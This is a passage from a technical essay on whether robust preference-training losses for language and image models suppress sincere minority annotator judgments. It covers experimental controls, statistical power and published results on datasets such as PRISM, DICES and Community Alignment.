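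To check whether a gap between real groups is due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the demographic profiles among annotators, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did. This takes no retraining, because the losses don't use the profiles. RE-PO uses annotators' identities, so testing it also requires shuffling the identifiers among the labels and retraining. If consistent dissenters fare better afterwards, RE-PO's reliability scores probably caused the harm.

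The last control equalises group sizes by training on as many majority annotators as minority ones. If the minority was harmed because it was outnumbered, the harm should disappear. The smaller training set could change the results by itself, so the researcher should also train on a random subset of the same size that keeps the original group proportions.

### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
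|---|---|
| The minority's accuracy falls and other people's doesn't; the subject-based planted minority also loses; the gap shrinks when groups are equal in size | Suppression |
| Accuracy holds or rises in every group; the loss repairs random flips; the subject-based planted minority survives | Noise removal |
| The minority's prediction loss gets worse, but accuracy doesn't change and rescaling removes the difference | Ambiguous: the loss may have removed errors or made the model overconfident |
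| The minority's accuracy falls even when groups are equal in size | Ambiguous: the group's pairs may be harder or its labels noisier |
| Accuracy falls by a similar amount in every group | Ambiguous: the loss may be badly tuned |
| The minority's accuracy doesn't change, but DPO never learned its preference | Uninformative: there was nothing to suppress |

Even the clearest of these results would only show that the model had lost a predictable pattern in the minority's judgments. The pattern could be a value, a taste for short answers or a shared misunderstanding of the task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any consistency test but disagree with one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". The researcher should therefore read the pairs that DPO ranked correctly and the robust loss didn't. In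 a new study, annotators could judge a sample of these pairs again some weeks later, with the responses in a different order.

It's best not to remove inconsistent annotators before the test. In PluriHarms, removing them changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. A filter with that much effect could remove a minority from the data before any of the losses is applied, or make an ordinary group look like a minority.

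### Minorities who bring their own prompts

The twenty annotators who chose 1963 were outvoted on a question that everyone answered. This can't happen in PRISM, where one person normally judges each set of responses. If a participant from Sabah asks about Borneo and prefers 1963, that preference is the majority view on the pair because no one else voted.

A robust loss can still harm this participant because the model also learns from other people. If the model has learned the majority's answer from similar conversations, the loss will discount this participant's label as a probable error, and training may stop before the model learns what makes the Borneo prompt different.

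To test this explanation, the researcher can delete other groups' pairs on similar prompts and retrain both models. If the minority's accuracy recovers more under the robust loss than under DPO, other people's labels were overriding the minority's. Deleting an equal number of unrelated pairs from the same people would show how much of the change comes from having less data. Similar prompts are fairly easy to find, because 70% of the opening prompts fitted one of the 22 topics that Kirk and colleagues identified. For the other 30%, the researcher would have to find the nearest individual matches.

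With Community Alignment, a researcher can study people who are outvoted on the same prompt. For each shared prompt, the researcher can train on half of the annotators and test on the other half. Each choice gives three pairs, in which the chosen response is preferred to each of the others. The researcher can also test DPO-PRO, since each pair has several votes.

One set of annotators should determine which response is less popular, and a different set should supply the labels for testing how well the model fits the minority view. Some 8–2 splits come from evenly divided populations. If the same votes were used for both purposes, a model that correctly predicted an even division would seem to underestimate support for the response that eight annotators chose.

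### Two uses for DICES

DICES has no preference pairs, but researchers can use it as an outside check on models trained on PRISM. They can measure whether a model's implicit rewards follow one group's harm ratings less closely after training with a robust loss.

Rewards for replies in different conversations aren't directly comparable, because preference training determines only differences between responses to the same prompt. The researcher can instead write a cautious reference reply for each DICES conversation and calculate the model's margin for the actual reply over the reference. For each rater, fit is then the probability that a reply the rater called unsafe has a lower margin than one they called safe, and guessing would score 0.5. A rater's general strictness doesn't affect this score, and everyone in DICES-350 judged the same 350 conversations, so differences in topic can't explain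 a gap between groups.

If the robust loss lowers this score for Black raters but not for White raters, it has made the model worse at identifying what Black raters consider harmful. That would matter if the model were used to screen replies for safety. It wouldn't show that training suppressed Black participants' labels, because the DICES raters supplied none of the training data and PRISM's participants scored overall quality. The ethnic groups are also small, with 13 to 25 raters each in Aroyo and colleagues' filtered data.

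The other use of DICES is to train a classifier on it. The DPO loss for a pair is the standard logistic loss applied to the margin, so the formulas for rDPO, Dr. DPO and the sigmoid loss still apply if a classifier's score for "unsafe" replaces the margin. The researcher trains the classifier on ratings from half of the 104 raters and compares its predictions with the other half's ratings of the same conversations. Where 20% of raters object to a reply, a classifier trained with each loss should assign "unsafe" the same probability that the loss produced for 1963 in the free fit of the 80/20 pair. With 52 raters in each half, DICES allows a much more precise test of these predictions on real disagreements than Community Alignment, which has ten annotators per prompt.

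This experiment could show that a type of loss overrides real minorities who rated the same items as everyone else, but not that the same thing happens when a language model learns from preference pairs. A rater's strictness doesn't cancel out in single ratings as it does in comparisons, so a classifier might override a few strict raters who would have agreed with everyone else about which of two replies was worse. Community Alignment provides better evidence about preference training because its annotators chose between replies, although its shared prompts avoid the sensitive subjects that DICES covers.

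### How many annotators a test needs

In Raj's held-out set of 278 people and 5,402 pairs, a group that makes up 10% of participants would have about 28 people and 540 pairs. Raj's reward model ranked 64% of the held-out pairs correctly. If the 540 pairs were independent, the standard error for a group with this accuracy would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{540}} \approx 0.021$$

and the 95% interval would be about ±4 percentage points. But a model that misjudges someone once is more likely to misjudge them again. If results on two pairs from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, and each person has $k$ pairs, the variance increases by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With $k = 19.4$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.05, the factor is 1.92 and the interval is about ±6 points. The group's real accuracy could then be anywhere from 58 to 70%.

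Raj's own interval for the whole held-out set is 62.7 to 65.3%, as narrow as it would be if the pairs were independent. A correlation of 0.05 would have widened it from ±1.3 to ±1.8 points. *PEBS* describes a method for PRISM that accounts for such correlation by resampling whole people. If the interval comes from that method, the correlation is probably close to zero and ±4 is a better estimate for the 10% group. The correlation could still be higher within a minority whose members all reject the responses that the model predicts people will like.

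With $\rho$ at 0.05, collecting more pairs from the same 28 people would not bring the interval below ±4 points, but adding people could. If the researcher splits PRISM into five parts and holds out each in turn, all 139 or so members of the group contribute test data, and the interval narrows to about ±2.5 points. Community Alignment has more annotators, who made about 65 comparisons each on average. Holding out a fifth of them would put about 72 members of a 10% group in the test set, for an interval of about ±3 points.

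The test measures the difference between the two models' accuracies, so it doesn't require a precise estimate of either one. Both models judge the same pairs, and a pair that both get right or both get wrong has no effect on the difference. If exactly one model is right on 10% of pairs (another assumption), the interval for the difference is about ±3.7 points with Raj's split. Testing the models on separate samples of this size would widen it to ±7.9 points.

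Even with paired comparisons, the true drop in accuracy would have to be about 5.3 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. DPO would have to be right on about 41 of the 54 pairs on which only one model is right. Holding out each fifth of the data in turn would lower the detectable drop to about 2.4 points. That estimate is slightly optimistic because the five training sets overlap and results vary between training runs. Imai and colleagues tested differences in overall win rates by randomly reversing the sign of the difference on each prompt and checking how often this produced an overall difference as large as the observed one. For group comparisons, the researcher should reverse the signs by annotator, so that each person's pairs stay together.

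### Many groups at once

Yang counts 60 demographic groups in PRISM. Comparing five robust losses with DPO for each group would require 300 tests, and about 15 would be significant at the 5% level even if no loss suppressed any group's views. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. But with 300 tests and Raj's split, the smallest drop that a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting in a 10% group rises from 5.3 to 8.7 points. A better approach is to choose a few groups and losses in advance and use the other comparisons only to suggest hypotheses to test on new data.

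Demographic groups may not be the best choice. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and politics, predicted how participants used the scoring scale. After a Bonferroni correction, only gender still had an effect. It explained 1.8% of the variation in how high people's scores were in general, and that difference would cancel out in a comparison between two responses.

Another option is to group participants by their answers to PRISM's opening survey. Participants mostly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Groups based on these answers would be independent of the training labels, because participants answered before talking to any chatbot. However, Kirk and colleagues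 found only weak correlations between what people said in the survey and how they later rated responses.

Intersecting groups have even fewer people. If half of a 10% group are women, the held-out set has about 14 of them, and the interval for the paired difference widens from ±3.7 to ±5.2 points. A group defined by two unrelated traits, each shared by 10% of participants, would have about three people. A multilevel model can steady the estimates by pulling small groups' results towards the average, but this could hide the harm the test is meant to find. Raj used the same technique to adjust for how individuals score responses. It improved predictions for 71.9% of people and worsened them for 28.1%, and *PEBS* recommends a separate check on minority raters where unusual views matter. A researcher who uses such a model should also publish the unadjusted figures for each group.

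## What experiments have shown so far

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains models with robust preference losses on PRISM, DICES or Community Alignment and reports how well the models fit each group of annotators. The comparison by Imai and colleagues comes closest in design, but their loss allows for differences in how strongly people hold their preferences, not for wrong labels. Other researchers have either used methods that resist wrong labels without breaking down the results by group, or broken down the results but studied random errors instead of sincere disagreement.

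### Results by country on PRISM

The most informative result comes from an experiment with a different aim. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) wanted a separate reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they treat as the majority. For each country, they further trained an existing reward model, which they call the global model, on the preferences of 85% of the country's participants. They took the test pairs from the other 15%.

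Their method, SCPO, combines two steps. A filter discards the pairs on which the annotator agrees with the global model, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. A weighting rule then reduces the influence of labels that the global model contradicts. The weight of a label is

$$W = \min\big(e^{(r(x,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_l))/c},\ 1\big)$$

where $r$ is the global model's reward and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 1$, if the global model gives the annotator's choice a 20% chance of winning, the label counts as a quarter of a label.

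The weighting rule has much the same effect as a robust loss, except that a fixed model determines which labels are suspect. If the global model gives 1957 a probability of 0.8, the 20 votes for 1963 count as five. The fitted minority probability is then 5/85, or about 0.06, the same as under Dr. DPO with $b = 2$. The rule can also cancel out a national majority. If 80 of a country's 100 annotators chose 1963 and the global model still gave 1957 a probability of 0.8, those 80 votes would count as 20, the same as the votes of the other 20 annotators.

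The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries for the smaller of the two reward models that Oh and colleagues trained. They report accuracy on all of a country's test pairs and on the pairs they consider specific to that country. The percentages imply that these country-specific pairs are the ones the global model got wrong. In Mexico, for example, the figures fit a test set of 366 pairs, of which the global model got 189 right and 177 wrong. The last column is calculated from the other two.

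| Training | All test pairs | Annotator contradicts global model | Annotator agrees with global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Filter and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |
| Filter and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Reversed weighting (extra weight on disagreement) | 56.6% | 46.7% | 64% |
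| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 36% |

Weighting alone lowered accuracy by nine points compared with equal weights on the pairs where annotators contradicted the global model. The drop occurred in all seven countries and ranged from 3.5 points in Israel to 14.1 in Mexico. Overall accuracy fell by only one point because the weighted models did about five points better on the pairs where annotators agreed with the global model.

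Suppression would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Some of the labels that contradict the global model are mistakes, and a model that learned to ignore them would also score lower on these pairs. If they were all random mistakes, ignoring them shouldn't lower overall accuracy, but it fell by 4.1 points in Mexico and 3.6 in New Zealand, while rising by 3.0 in South Africa. The two falls could be due to chance. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of Mexico's pairs, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±4 points, and it would be wider if a model's errors cluster by person.

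The weighted models may also have learned less in general. The global model scores 0% on these pairs by definition, and reducing the weight of labels that contradict it keeps a new model closer to that starting point.

Oh and colleagues might not see the fall as a problem, because they warn that a very high score on country-specific pairs might indicate a biased model. They argue that the more strongly the global model contradicts a label, the less likely the label is to reflect a real cultural preference. This may be true of labeling mistakes, but a mainstream model could also strongly contradict a community's most distinctive views, in which case the rule would protect mild differences of taste but not those views.

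### Results scored by general taste

Researchers have also tested robust methods on data that contains real disagreement, without identifying who disagreed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with image generators in *When Preferences Diverge*. They use "minority samples" to mean both mistaken labels and sincere but unusual tastes, and their method, Adaptive-DPO, deliberately reduces the influence of both. In one example, they asked 25 people to choose the better of two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen chose the one that the original annotator had rejected, so the dataset's label matched the preference of the other seven (28%).

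Adaptive-DPO compares the current model with averaged copies of its earlier states. For each label, it calculates how strongly these versions contradict the label on average and how much their margins vary. The product of the two is a score $u$, and the label's weight is $1/(1 + ku)$, where $k$ is 10 for the smaller generator, so a score of 0.1 halves the weight. If every version contradicts a label by the same amount, the score is zero because the margins don't vary, and the label keeps its full weight. In principle, this could spare some consistent minority preferences, but the experiments don't report the results by group needed to check this.

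The researchers trained the smaller generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on 959,000 preferences. Its images averaged −0.15 on ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people will like, before preference training, 0.16 after DPO, 0.20 after Chowdhury and colleagues' robust loss, and 0.43 after Adaptive-DPO. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, the average was −0.05 after DPO and 0.31 after Adaptive-DPO.

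Adaptive-DPO's lead over DPO was 0.27 without added errors and 0.36 with 30% of labels flipped. The lead without added errors may arise because the original labels contain many mistakes, or because reducing the influence of unusual tastes raises the score by itself. ImageReward scores can't show which explanation is right, because ImageReward estimates what people in general like. A generator that stopped making the kind of picture the seven people preferred would not score lower.

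Another of the study's comparisons shows this problem more clearly. The researchers had four scoring models, including ImageReward, vote on every pair alongside the original human label, so three models could outvote the human. They then trained a generator on the majority's choices. It scored 0.32 on ImageReward, twice as high as ordinary DPO, but ImageReward had helped choose its training labels.

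Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently from random flips. They also suggest that noise in text data is mostly errors, because people judge text by relatively simple criteria, such as length or accuracy. The disagreements that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined in *Diverging Preferences* are evidence against this, since annotators most often preferred different responses because of length and level of detail.

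For text, *PLC-DPO* provides the broadest comparison of robust methods, covering 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, with another reward model as the judge. When no label errors were added, the average win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 50.3% for Dr. DPO, 49.2% for RE-PO, 46.7% for ROPO and 60.5% for PLC-DPO, so the first three were no better than DPO on average. ROPO's average ranged from 34.6% on one dataset to 59.6% on another. After the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in one dataset, all four methods beat DPO, with win rates from 54.3% for Dr. DPO to 72.3% for PLC-DPO. A developer whose labels are fairly clean may therefore gain little from some of these losses, which weakens the case for accepting any harm to minorities.

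*PLC-DPO* also includes a test on human disagreement. A model trained on UltraFeedback assigned weights to pairs from MultiPref, which it had not been trained on. The weight on "tie" was hardly higher when annotators disagreed than when they were unanimous. Even on 1,274 pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the weight averaged only 0.100, compared with 0.081 on unanimous pairs.

In a related test, the researchers used pairs of responses with equal scores. The weight on "the label is right" averaged 0.711 on these pairs, compared with 0.789 on ordinary ones. The weight on "tie" rose from 0.084 to 0.094, while the weight on "reversed" rose from 0.127 to 0.194. Nearly seven-eighths of the weight that moved away from the label went to the opposite preference. If the same happens when people sincerely disagree, the tie option will protect minority views much less than its name suggests.

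The paper offers evidence that PLC-DPO is not just confirming its own mistakes. On 8,000 new pairs, the weight on "reversed" predicted fairly well which labels an independent reward model would contradict. A contradicted label had a higher weight than an uncontradicted one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This makes random errors in PLC-DPO's judgments a less likely explanation for its corrections. But the two models may have learned the same majority preferences, so their agreement doesn't show that the annotator made a mistake.

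### Whether smaller groups share the benefit

An older experiment with image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that robust losses benefit all groups equally, though their defenders can argue that removing errors improves the model for everyone, including minorities. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images in a standard collection. The smaller group contained 30% of the images. They then flipped labels at random and trained classifiers with three methods designed for noisy labels, including one robust loss.

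They then measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 images an 80% chance of showing a certain object, about 80 of them will show it. The larger group's calibration held up as long as fewer than 25% of labels were wrong, but the smaller group's was sensitive to even low error rates.

The noise-aware methods seem to have left an existing inequality in place, but this result doesn't show that they harmed the smaller group. In the study's other experiments, which used ordinary training on text and tables of personal data, smaller groups were also more sensitive to errors, and flipping 5% of the training labels could noticeably change their calibration. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a large group still has enough correct examples for a model to learn from, while a small one may not.

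All the errors in the experiment were random flips, so it can't show what happens to sincere minority judgments. It does weaken the argument that cleaner data will help a minority enough to make up for the sincere labels it loses, because the group most in need of protection from errors received the least.

### Training on every rating

Ali and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary DPO learns a group's preferences, which a robust loss could then suppress. They used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and repeated this with seven base models. Training on women's toxicity ratings produced responses that were 0.035 less toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings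 than on Black participants'. These differences are statistically significant but small. For comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242.

The team's comparison of ways to merge the ratings, described earlier, is relevant to the most extreme robust losses because the sigmoid loss, when fitted without constraints, gives the same result as majority voting. The paper's main result is that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did.

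Keeping every rating also meant training on more data, with 5,475 ratings instead of at most 1,761. The extra data probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because averaging achieved about 85% of the improvement over majority voting without it.

A more mundane explanation is that majority voting broke ties at random. With about three raters per response and a five-point scale, all three can easily give different ratings, and the "majority" rating is then one rater's judgment chosen by chance. Consistent with this, using only the first rater's judgment reduced toxicity by 0.146, almost as much as the 0.158 from majority voting. Much of the 53% may come from replacing a randomly chosen rating with more reliable information, not from preserving minority views.

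A lower toxicity score also can't show that a model fits a minority better. Training on women's ratings produced less toxic responses than training on men's, so a method could lower toxicity by ignoring men's ratings.

### Methods that use group or annotator information

A developer who knows who gave each label can train separate reward models for different groups instead of distrusting unusual labels. SCPO does this by country, so that annotators elsewhere cannot outvote a country's own annotators. Oh and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 7 points over a model trained on all of a country's pairs with equal weights. The largest gain was in Mexico, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.7%, but the same version lost an average of 0.4 points across the other six countries. The tuned version did better overall, with an average gain of 1.3 points and a largest gain of 2.5.

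Small test sets make these results uncertain. A country with 60 participants, for example, would have only nine in its test set. Separate national models also can't represent a minority within a country. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in their YouGov survey that values varied much more within countries than between them.

Other methods keep a single model but change how much each group counts. Ramesh and colleagues' Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) is designed to minimise the loss of whichever group the model currently fits worst, by giving more weight during training to groups with high losses. Oh and colleagues point out that this doesn't let anyone steer the model towards a particular minority.

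Group Distributional Preference Optimization is designed to reproduce the range of views within a group. The model learns how common different beliefs are and which responses suit each one. In the Malaysian example, the goal would be for the model to give each date roughly as often as people favour it. Ordinary DPO with a small $\beta$ fails to do this.

Sana and colleagues applied sortition-weighted training to PRISM. The method borrows from citizens' assemblies, which use a lottery to select members who resemble the wider population. It can help a minority that is underrepresented among the annotators. Suppose that people from Sabah and Sarawak are 30% of the population but only 10% of the annotators, and that 60% of them choose 1963, compared with 3% of people from the peninsula. Weighting the annotators to match the population would raise the share of votes for 1963 from about 9% to 20%.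 A robust loss could still reduce that 20% afterwards.

Raj's adjustment for how each participant uses the scoring scale can remove differences caused by generous or harsh scoring before a robust loss treats them as noise. It cannot restore an overruled preference, because rescaling a person's scores doesn't change which response that person scored highest.

More ambitious methods learn what each person likes. According to Oh and colleagues, one such method, PAL, describes each user as a mixture of several typical sets of preferences, and another, VPL, summarises a user's preferences in a short list of learned numbers. They object that researchers have mostly tested these methods on simulated or image preferences and reported averages over users, which don't show whether a method serves every group equally well.

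### When the worst-off group has the noisiest labels

Protecting the worst-off group and resisting wrong labels can require opposite changes to training. Group-robust methods give more weight to examples from a group with a high loss, because the model fits that group badly, while methods that resist wrong labels give high-loss examples less weight because they may be mistakes. A high loss alone doesn't show which change is appropriate.

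The group-robust objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss for group $g$. In the earlier Malaysian example, 18 of the 30 annotators from Sabah and Sarawak chose 1963, along with two of the 70 from the peninsula. Under ordinary DPO, the fitted probability of 1963 is 0.20. The group from Sabah and Sarawak has the higher loss there, so the group-robust objective raises the probability until the two groups' losses are equal, at exactly 0.50. Reaching this point gives each label from the two states 11 times the weight of a label from the peninsula. Dr. DPO with $b = 2$ instead gives each vote for 1963 a quarter of the weight of a vote for 1957, and the probability falls to 0.06.

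The group-robust result is an improvement if the aim is to treat the two groups equally, but the same objective can do badly when one group labels carelessly, because that group can determine the result. Suppose the 30 annotators clicked at random, with 15 votes for each year, and the other 70 all chose 1957. Ordinary DPO would give 1963 a probability of 0.15. The group-robust objective would again give it 0.50, because the random clickers' loss is high at every probability and lowest at 0.50.

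One way to reduce this problem is to subtract each group's minimum loss, as in the measure of minority regret described earlier. Random clickers are hard to predict under any model, so this subtraction removes much of their apparent disadvantage. Minimising the largest remaining loss would give 1963 a probability of 0.20 in the example with random clickers and 0.28 in the example with sincere disagreement. The minority still gets more influence than under ordinary DPO, and the random clickers do much less damage. But 0.20 is still worse than DPO's 0.15, and the correct value is zero. It is impossible to tell from losses alone whether an evenly divided group is careless or sincerely divided.

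SCPO comes closest to attempting both kinds of protection, because its filter concentrates on disagreement and its weighting limits the influence of the strongest disagreements. Reversing the weighting, which is closer to what a group-robust method does, raised accuracy on the pairs that contradicted the global model from 27.4% to 46.7% but lowered overall accuracy from 62.1% to 56.6%. Training only on pairs that passed the filter produced models that did worse than chance overall, because they had mostly learned to oppose the global model. Filtering and weighting together reached 40.6% accuracy on the pairs that contradicted the global model and 62.7% overall.

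The combination therefore avoided most of the harm from emphasising disagreement. This result doesn't show that the weighting removed errors and kept sincere views, because nobody knew which labels were errors and which were sincere. Oh and colleagues say that some of the strongest disagreements may be annotation errors. The tuned version had the best overall accuracy, but on the contradictory pairs it was only 1.3 points more accurate than training with equal weights.

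Adebayo and colleagues estimated how changing each training label would affect a particular group's calibration, rather than treating every high-loss label as suspect. They used a mathematical approximation that avoids retraining the model for each label, then corrected the labels that seemed to do the most harm. In tests where they had flipped 10 to 30% of the labels, their method was 10 to 40% better at finding the examples that mattered for a group than methods based only on the model's overall loss.

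On preference data, such a method could keep an unusual label if it helped the model fit a minority's preferences, and correct it if it didn't. But the method would need reliable test labels from that minority. If the same people misread the task in both the training and test data, it would preserve their mistakes as if they were views.
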